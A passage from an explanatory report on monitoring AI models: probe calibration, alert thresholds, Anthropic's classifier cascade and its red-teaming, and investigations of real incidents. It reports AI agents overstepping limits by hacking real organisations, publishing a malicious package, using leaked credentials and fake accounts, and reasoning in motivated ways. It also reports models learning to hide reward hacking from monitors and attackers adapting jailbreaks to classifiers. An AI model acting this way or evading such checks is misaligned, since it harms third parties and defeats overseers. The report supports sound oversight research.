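true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose an auditor with 87% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 6.64% of sessions. The true rate of problem sessions is then (0.0664 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05), or 2%. This calculation could help an operator notice a fault that spreads after an update, but it fails for rare misuse. If one session in 100,000 involved misuse, the auditor would flag 5.0008% of sessions. An operator who believed the false positive rate was 4.9% would then overestimate the misuse more than a hundredfold.

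### Auditing traffic that no monitor flagged

The operator in this example doesn't know that its probe misses seven attacks a day. To look for missed attacks, it could review a random 5% of the unflagged traffic. That sample would have about 500,000 exchanges but, on average, only 0.35 of the seven missed attacks. On seven days out of ten it would contain none. A language model with a 1% false positive rate would also raise about 5,000 false alarms while reviewing the sample.

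The same audit would quickly reveal a large failure. If a model update broke the probe and caused it to miss all 100 attacks, the sample would contain five of them on average and at least one on more than 99% of days. The audit would work even better for a common fault, such as an agent that misreports its results in 2% of sessions. A sample of a few thousand sessions would then be enough.

Operators can find rare misses with less reading by choosing which exchanges to sample. The reviewing model in the example discards about 9,900 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. A 5% sample of those discarded alerts has about 500 exchanges and an expected 0.47 real attacks. That is more attacks than expected in the sample of unflagged traffic, for a thousandth of the reading. Exchanges that scored just below the probe's threshold are also worth sampling. Neither sample would include an attack with a very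 low score, so the operator still needs some random auditing. Incident responders should also check what score the probe gave each attack they learn about by other means.

Random audits might also deter an AI agent from misbehaving, if its training penalises violations that auditors find. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this with an economic model of enforcement. In their model, rare audits are enough to deter violations if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be checked. Otherwise, auditing can lead the agent to hide its violations better. They cite the July breach, in which the agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it. Probe scores that the serving software saves outside the agent's reach might be harder to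 falsify than the agent's own command logs, but the analysis doesn't cover probes.

### What a score leaves out

A score of 0.9 does not usually mean a 90% chance of harm. A monitor is calibrated if 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are harmful, and calibration depends on how common harm is. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful. An exchange that scores 0.9 in that set is nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. In the illustrative operator's traffic, harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so an exchange with the same score has only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful.

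The operator can calibrate the probe's scores by grouping past alerts by score and recording what share of each group people confirmed. It has to do this again when the model, the probe or the traffic changes. Some text monitors produce coarser scores. METR found that language models asked for a score from 0 to 10 rarely gave anything other than 0 or 10, so their scores do little to rank a queue of alerts.

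Even a calibrated score doesn't measure severity. A request to guess a neighbour's wifi password and a request to shut down a hospital's network might both score 0.95, because the probe was trained to recognise attacks, not to estimate damage. An operator could train another probe on the stakes of a conversation, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and use it to order the queue. The potential harm also depends on facts outside the model, such as whether an agent has access to the hospital's systems or is working in a sandbox.

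Intent is even harder to judge, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests and produce nearly identical activations. To tell them apart, a responder may need to see the account's history, find out who owns the target system, or get proof that the owner agreed to the test.

A score for one exchange also doesn't show whether many alerts have a common cause. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point out that judges reading one trace at a time miss failures visible only across several, as in misuse campaigns and covert sabotage. Simply giving an auditing agent a large collection of traces doesn't solve this, because it doesn't scale.

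Grouping alerts by account also improves precision. Suppose the illustrative operator has 200,000 accounts with 50 exchanges each, and the 100 harmful exchanges come from five accounts with 20 each. If the probe's false alarms occurred at random at a rate of 0.1%, only about four harmless accounts would have three or more alerts in a day, while the five attackers would have about 19 each. Reviewers could then open about nine accounts instead of 10,000 exchanges. In practice, false alarms aren't random, and one security teacher could cause dozens a day, but a reviewer who recognises the teacher's account can dismiss them all at once. Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts, so the operator should also try grouping alerts by target, reused wording and time.

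Reviewers can also group alerts by their activations. If 40 alerts from different accounts share the same unusual combination of active features, they may come from one attack template, even if the wording differs. They may also be false alarms with one cause, such as the probe reacting to a particular programming library, and fixing that error would remove all 40.

### Thresholds for logging, review and blocking

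An operator can compare costs and benefits to decide which alerts justify which response. If c is the cost of acting on a false alarm and b is the benefit of acting on a real one, acting pays when precision is above

break-even precision = c / (c + b)

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through an example with a monitor built on sparse autoencoder features. A company uses a language model to draft replies to its customers, and 2% of the drafts contain an error. The example assumes that sending out an error costs $50 and that having a senior member of staff check a correct draft costs $0.42, so checking flagged drafts saves money if more than 0.83% of them are wrong. With the threshold that minimised total cost, the monitor saved 99.1% of the $1,000 that errors would otherwise cost per 1,000 queries.

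The best choice of monitors in that example depended on how common errors were. At a 2% error rate, the feature monitor alone did best. At 20%, it was cheaper to flag every draft that triggered either the feature monitor or a simple rule-based check.

For the illustrative operator, the costs might look like this (all the amounts are invented).

| Response to an alert | Cost if the alert is false | Benefit if it is real | Break-even precision |
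|---|---|---|---|
| Save the exchange and its scores | $0.0001 | $10 | 0.001% |
| Have a language model review it | $0.02 | $1,000 | 0.002% |
| Have a person review it | $10 | $1,000 | 1% |
| Block the answer automatically | $100 | $1,000 | 9% |

At the 0.1% setting, the probe's alerts have a precision of 0.9%. That is easily enough to justify saving them and passing them to the reviewing model, but not quite enough to justify sending them straight to people. The alerts that the reviewing model also flags have a precision of 46%, which would justify blocking. If correlated errors reduced this to 6%, they would justify only review by a person. These figures are averages, and alerts just above a threshold are less reliable than those far above it. The operator should therefore lower a threshold only as long as the additional alerts are themselves worth acting on.

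The benefit of blocking a request also depends on the harm it prevents. If stopping a request for nerve agent instructions were worth $1 million to the operator, blocking would be worthwhile even at a precision of 0.01%. A single threshold for all kinds of misuse would therefore either block too many programmers or let through too many of the worst requests.

Many more false alarms are acceptable when the response is milder than blocking. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines monitors that flag errors in a model's reasoning. If a flag only makes the model reconsider the step, the monitor can be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve overall accuracy. That result concerns mistakes rather than misuse, but an operator could respond to a doubtful alert in a similar way, such as by pausing an agent until the user confirms a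 deletion. A false alarm would then delay an honest user by a few seconds instead of ending the session.

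## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Most test results so far come from recorded or prepared attacks, where the attackers had no chance to react to the monitor. Real attackers change a failed request and try again. How well a monitor holds up depends largely on how much attackers can find out about it.

### What an adversary can find out

An ordinary user of a closed model learns only whether the answer arrived, not whether a probe, a text classifier or the model's own training caused a refusal. Activation monitors have a small advantage over text monitors in keeping attackers from experimenting. Some text classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are public, so if an operator uses one unchanged, attackers can experiment on a private copy. Nobody outside the company can do this with a probe on a closed model, because they can't compute the activations.

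An attacker who needs a thousand attempts will probably trigger many alerts before succeeding, and an operator that groups alerts by account may be able to ban the account in time. This works equally well with either kind of monitor.

A user who can copy the model's weights, because they are public or stolen, is in a much stronger position. If this user only wants a harmful answer, they can run the copy without a monitor. A monitor still matters when the deployed model has something that the copy lacks. If a hospital gives an open-weight model access to patients' records, an attacker has to go through the hospital's system to reach those records. But the attacker can first study the model's activations on a private copy, without leaving any refusals in the hospital's logs. Copying the weights helps less against a text monitor, because it is a separate model that the attacker may not have.

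Research has shown that an adversary with access to a probe, or to the training of the model it monitors, can defeat the probe. The hospital should therefore guard the probe's weights, thresholds and training examples as carefully as its passwords, and shouldn't make the probe its only monitor.

Training can also act as an adversary, even without an attacker. If a developer rewards a model for not being flagged, training favours whatever lowers the monitor's score, whether or not the behaviour improves. The model may learn to word things differently, which lowers a text monitor's score, or to represent the same plan differently, which lowers a probe's score. The developer controls this adversary, unlike the other two.

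### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested a probe against people who could adapt to it. The probe was part of a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results don't cover cyberattacks, fraud or agents that act without authorisation.

The system's predecessor used only text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a pair of classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what content is harmful and what is permissible. The pair increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could get past the pair with exchanges in which the input and output each looked harmless alone.

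The disguise that evaded the pair also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single text classifier that reads the output together with the input. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more. To save money, Anthropic then put a smaller text classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of the traffic. In the final version, a linear probe does that first screening. It scores every exchange while the model is writing, and if the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines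 the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a monitor's total before the sigmoid. Suppose the probe gives a disguised exchange 4, but the disguise causes the text classifier to give it −2. The combined score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the system would still refuse if its threshold were 1. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini, the text monitor alone decides the uncertain cases, so the same error there would let the exchange through.

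Combining the scores helps because the two monitors make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than a second text classifier did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either alone or the two text classifiers together. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

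As in any cascade, the text classifier never reads an attack that gets a low score from the probe, so the probe's threshold has to be low. In production, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the original pair | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
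|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone and an eighth as much as the cascade of two text classifiers. If the original pair adds 23% to the cost of running the model, as Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system adds less than 1%.

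Anthropic measured the refusal rate from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the original pair refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems, which used no probe, refused less than the final one. The probe greatly reduced the computation the system needed, but it did not reduce refusals. It nearly matched the Haiku classifier on recorded attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

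Some refused requests may have been real attacks, so a refusal rate is also not the same as a false positive rate. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day. If only 100 of the exchanges were harmful, at least 4,900 of those refusals would be mistakes. That many mistakes may be tolerable, because a refused user can usually rephrase the question, but it would be far too many for people to investigate.

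### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all eight questions. It gave them sample questions with marking criteria, which real attackers wouldn't have. A language model marked each answer, and an answer counted if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

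Over an estimated 1,736 hours, the red-teamers found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop, and no universal jailbreak. That is a good result for a system that uses so little compute, but one discovery is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none almost half the time. Comparisons with the two older systems are even rougher, because Anthropic had since changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions.

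A universal jailbreak may exist even if no one has found it. Participants in the bounty programme for the cascade of two text classifiers also found none, but experts outside the programme found several, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme can show roughly how much work an attack takes, but a well-funded group may be willing to do more than the participants did.

The definition of high-risk also leaves out attacks that matter to an operator. A method that produces one detailed answer about a nerve agent but fails on the other seven questions doesn't count as high-risk, even though that answer would be an incident in a live service.

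However, a live service could have stopped some of these attackers much earlier by responding to patterns of refusals, a defence that the red-teaming results don't include. The red-teamers averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, whoever found the high-risk jailbreak made about 3,400 attempts first and probably triggered many refusals. The operator would lose this defence if attackers spread their attempts over many accounts.

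Anthropic also found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, even when the classifiers are sound. Probes may be especially vulnerable, because an error in the serving engine can silently give them the wrong activations. An operator should therefore rerun known attacks through the complete live system after every upgrade, not just through the probe.

### Are probes harder to fool than text monitors?

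In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* compared simple probes with strong text classifiers and found that the probes were about as accurate and more robust to adversarial pressure at every level of attacker access it tested. The two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, and the paper recommended using both. Both can still fail against an attacker with full access.

Later tests support the finding about errors better than the finding about robustness. Cunningham and colleagues, like McKenzie and colleagues before them, found that a probe and a text monitor work better together than either does alone. But the probe alone did slightly worse than the Haiku classifier on recorded attacks. The comparison may have favoured the probe, because the people who wrote those attacks had probably been trying to get past text classifiers.

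The other evidence is mixed. In a replay, the Iris Cyber Probe caught most of the successful attacks, but the attacker had received no feedback from it. On Gemini, the text monitor missed about half as many rewritten attacks as the selected probe. None of these tests gave attackers equal time and feedback against a probe and a text monitor of similar quality, so it is still unclear which is harder to fool. An operator that runs both doesn't need to know, provided that an attack has to get past both.

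### Why developers don't reward a clean reading

Training a model against a monitor that catches cheating can also teach the model to evade the monitor. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a task's tests and loses 2 points if the monitor flags it for cheating. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, an honest attempt earns 0, a flagged cheat earns −1 and an unflagged cheat earns 1. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns −0.8 points on average, so training mostly discourages it. But the cheats that the monitor misses are the highest-scoring attempts at that task, and training reinforces whatever they have in common. If this gradually brings the monitor's recall below 50%, cheating earns more on average than an honest attempt.

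The small Google training run described earlier, in which the share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, is an example of this pressure. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been reaching the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common.

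If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have thought hacking had fallen modestly when it had risen. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, since they stayed roughly constant in the comparison run without it. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

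OpenAI made a similar mistake with less visible consequences. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the affected models' reasoning, although OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The two results are compatible because a grader that can see the reasoning may hardly use it, whereas a penalty for mentioning shortcuts directly discourages the model from mentioning them. OpenAI still expects enough pressure of this kind to make reasoning less informative, and it continues to avoid grading it.

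OpenAI's policy for its internal monitoring follows the same principle and keeps monitor verdicts out of individual training rewards. The account that describes its activation probes also discusses the risk of teaching agents to evade their monitors. Developers can still learn from the verdicts under such a policy. For example, if a monitor flags 5% of training runs for editing the tests, the developers can make the tests read-only, which removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding any run for escaping the monitor.

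A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts is selecting for low monitor scores. The pressure is much weaker than in training that uses those scores for thousands of rewards, but the chosen version may have few alerts partly because the monitor misses some of its bad behavior. A second monitor that played no part in the choice would give a fairer estimate of how that version behaves.

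### From written reasoning to activations

Google's figures cover only text, so they don't show how the penalty affected the model's activations, or whether a probe would still have detected the hacks that the reasoning no longer mentioned.

Activations may hold up better than what the model writes, because a model can stop writing that it will hard-code an answer and still do it, but it has to compute the answer either way. Training that removed every trace of that computation would also remove the model's ability to cheat in that way.

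But a probe may not be able to find any trace that remains. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, points out a similar gap in the case for monitoring written reasoning. When a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the relevant information must be somewhere in the text, but people may not be able to understand it. A linear probe is even more limited, because it reads only one direction in activations made up of thousands of numbers. To hide the information from the probe, training would only have to move it out of that direction.

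Written reasoning also has a safeguard that activations may lack. The DeepMind researchers note that models tend to think in ordinary language because they learned from so much of it, and a person can often notice when that language becomes strange or evasive. Nothing similar is known to keep a plan tied to one direction in the activations, and nobody would notice by eye if the plan moved to another. So Google's finding that a penalty can suppress the signal and leave the behaviour probably applies to probes as well. The size of the effect might be quite different, so the 36.4% figure can't be used to estimate it.

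Google could count the unmentioned hacks only because the solutions themselves showed signs of hacking. A developer could similarly measure the effect by collecting runs in which file records confirm that the model edited its tests, and checking the probe's recall on those runs at several points during training. If recall fell, the developer could train a new probe on the current activations. If the new probe worked, that would suggest the information had moved, while if it also failed, that would suggest the information had become harder to read with any probe.

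Developers need to set up such tests early. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't yet exist. The equivalent for probes is to save a set of confirmed incidents, and the model version that produced them, before any training that might affect the monitor.

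## Finding the cause of an incident

When a coding agent publishes a company's private key, its operator has to work out what the agent did, what it represented when it acted, and what in its context or training led it to act that way. An alert alone doesn't establish any of these. The operator can usually determine what the agent did from the transcript and file records. Activations can provide evidence of what it represented but didn't write down, and experiments are needed to establish what caused the action.

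Investigators can easily confuse what a model wrote with what it represented internally. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. At the time, Anthropic thought Claude had believed the targets were part of a simulation, because Claude kept writing this in its reasoning. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

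### Replaying an incident

Suppose a user asked an agent to fix a failing deployment, and the agent pushed a secret key to a public repository. The investigator first saves what is needed to recreate that moment: the exact text the model received, the model version with any fine-tuning, the sampling settings and the monitors' scores. The text the model received can differ from the full log because, during long tasks, agents periodically replace their history with a summary, a step called compaction. If the agent published the key after a compaction, it was acting on the summary, so the investigator needs the summary as well as the log.

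The investigator then runs the saved text through the saved model again, this time keeping the activations. This is faster than the original run because the model generates no new text and can process many of the recorded tokens at once. The activations can differ slightly from those in the original run if the hardware or the batch has changed.

The token just before the publishing command is a good place to look for active features. Suppose the investigator finds features for login credentials, public web pages and urgency. This list alone is weak evidence of the cause, because the credentials feature would also be active in an agent that handles a key safely. The investigator therefore replays similar runs in which nothing leaked and compares their features with those in the runs that leaked. If only the urgency feature is much stronger before the leaks, the user's message that the site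 was down and customers were waiting may have caused them.

To test this idea, the investigator changes one thing and has the model continue from that point many times, which is called resampling. One option is to edit the prompt. Another is to steer the model by removing the feature:

new activation = activation − strength × direction

In the earlier autoencoder example, a feature with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) had a strength of 2.2 in the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Removing the feature leaves (0.24, 0.32, 0.5). The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

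| Change before the command | Continuations that publish the key |
|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 |
| Delete the message about waiting customers | 15 of 100 |
| Delete an unrelated message of the same length | 58 of 100 |
| Remove the urgency feature | 20 of 100 |
| Remove a random direction of the same size | 57 of 100 |

The unrelated message and the random direction are controls. Without them, the investigator couldn't tell whether any disturbance at all would have stopped the leak. Here the message and the feature both matter, but neither fully explains the leak, since the agent still publishes the key in 15 or 20 continuations.

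Without these tests, the investigator would have only a correlation. The urgency feature might be active because the user was in a hurry, while a misleading repository name led the model to publish the key. The feature's activity might also be a result of the decision, if it responds to something the model wrote after settling on the shortcut. Or the feature might be mislabeled. Steering gives stronger evidence but can also mislead, because a large change to the activations may prevent the model from writing any working command. Even a clear result wouldn't explain how the model acquired the tendency during training.

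Deleted records rule out parts of this procedure. Without the text, nobody can replay or resample the run. If only the weights are gone, the investigator can still read what happened, but running the text through a newer model would show only how the newer model processes it. A monitor's own records can also be missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges on platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Finding dangerous exchanges among the 133 million chats therefore requires searching the raw transcripts, which would be impossible if Anthropic had deleted them.

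### Persona features and attribution

Two OpenAI laboratory studies from 2025 show how features can support a diagnosis. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues, investigated why a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the features that had changed most.

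The feature with the strongest control over the behaviour was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and removing it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. This suggests that the fine-tuning strengthened a general character that the model had already learned to represent, as well as teaching it to write bad code. The researchers knew which data had caused the problem because they had chosen it, but an operator investigating a real fault may have to consider dozens of changes to the training.

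That method compares two models and picks features by how much their strength changes, so it can pick a feature that has little effect on the answer. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing worked with one model. They sampled several answers to the same prompt, separated the bad ones from the good ones, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

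attribution ≈ strength × change in the answer's log-probability per unit of strength

Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 and each unit raises the log-probability of a bad answer by 0.01. Its attribution is the product of the two, 0.1. A second feature has a strength of 3 and an effect of 0.2 per unit, so its attribution is 0.6. An investigator who looked only at strength would choose the first feature, even though the second has the higher attribution. The features whose attribution differed most between bad and good answers were better at steering the behaviour than those chosen by strength.

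Dupré la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate advice and on a model that inappropriately validated users' beliefs, a fault much like the one in the April 2025 ChatGPT update. The estimate assumes that a feature's effect grows in proportion to its strength. This is only roughly true, so they had to confirm the result by steering. Developers could also use such a feature to repair a model.

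### Natural language autoencoders

A person still has to interpret a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

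A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of one activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from this description alone. The two are trained together by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reproduction is to the original. This training requires no labeled activations or example descriptions.

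If the verbalizer describes the activation for "bank" in a news story about a flooded river as "a noun", the reconstructor can produce only something like an average noun. It can get much closer with the description "the edge of a river, in a report about a flood". The verbalizer therefore learns to include what distinguishes each activation from others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

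However, the reward depends on the reconstruction, not on whether the description is true. If the story names no place and the verbalizer adds that the flood was in Ohio, the reconstructed activation may be hardly any worse, so training does little to discourage the invention. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the verbalizer reads. It recommends that auditors confirm even a recurring theme by other means before reporting it as a finding.

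The reconstructor allows one such check because it can turn an edited description back into an activation. According to the commentary, such edits changed the model's output in specific examples. This is causal evidence for those examples, but it doesn't show that every description is accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit models before release. Anthropic's September assessment used it on real incidents whose causes the investigators didn't know in advance.

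### What text analysis settled at Anthropic

The September assessment covers four incidents, all from cybersecurity evaluations rather than customer use. An outside partner built the exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a secret. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

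Anthropic found the incidents by searching the text of transcripts. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also had internet access. While assembling the missed transcripts for METR in August, staff found the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity.

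In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably security companies' scanners, installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic tested that statement by showing each tool result from the incident, on its own, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions came with reasoning that clearly identified the system as real. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

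Resampling showed what could change the model's behaviour.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the system was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of continuations instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often as before |
| Added one line saying that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of continuations looked for a simulated one |
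| Reminded it of the task's limits immediately before the action | Stopped in 90% of continuations |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

A reminder lost much of its effect after a few turns of the model's own work. Anthropic suspects that the momentum from this work also biased how the model interpreted new evidence. When asked directly whether its actions might cause harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 27% of the time if the question came as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

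The same kind of test led to a different diagnosis for Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for its fictional target. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. The model acted against the site in about two-thirds of continuations, with or without an added domain record that made the company look more real. A banner stating that access was prohibited reduced this to about 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. An operator who concluded that the model thought it was in a simulation in both incidents would have chosen the wrong fix for Opus 4.7.

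An internal research model eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. The good outcome may therefore have been luck, which nobody could have known from the original transcript alone.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to read the activations, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps", and gives a score for each word. Anthropic regards agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence.

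In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, words of uncertainty scored highly at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder's descriptions also suggested some doubt. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the autoencoder described a real one. The assessment doesn't give the rate for exercises that really were simulated, which would make the 19% more informative.

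The autoencoder also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" when applied to the model's answers to questions. Anthropic counted a signal only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five descriptions, and found one in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). But an answer that argues for a simulation is building a justification, so the autoencoder may just have described the text. For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It did not appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

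Anthropic calls the evidence from the activations inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The company's main findings of biased reasoning and recklessness do not depend on that evidence. Anthropic most trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable, but those sources are the least suitable for determining whether a model's statements are sincere.

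The incident also showed that written reasoning can badly mislead a text monitor. When Anthropic tested its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic also ran its cyber classifiers on the actions, using probe scores, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript tested. Those scores would have stopped the session in ordinary use, but they don't help much in finding the cause, because they indicate hacking, which the exercise required.

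### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic searched training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found mild versions of similar reasoning, such as a model arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. Classifiers flagged roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, and the rate did not rise during training. This is evidence that the training did not consistently reward such reasoning.

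A rarer pattern more closely resembled the incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website or application was simulated, which was true in those episodes. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

The strongest evidence came from changing the training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable. Later, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of impossible tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, average bias was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after the extra tasks and 4.1 in the released model.

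Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. But training can reduce a bias without reversing whatever caused it, and the company identified no single root cause. This part of the search relied on training transcripts, graders that read text, and a comparison between differently trained models, and the activation tools did not contribute to it.

### The dispute with the UK AI Security Institute

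Anthropic's October assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also during an evaluation. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, across 10 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval, which the developer never gave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

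The instructions were part of the cause. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions for some exercises prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions.

AISI's investigators replayed the worst run from a compaction summary, with a simulator supplying the tool results so that nothing reached the internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, then either had the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four additions that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet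 even with all 16, it still attacked in every continuation. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 continuations.

Mythos 5's answers were therefore a poor guide to what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that its bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For instance, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably towards finishing the task. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on written reasoning and answers, and lacked the information about training needed to confirm why the model reasoned this way.

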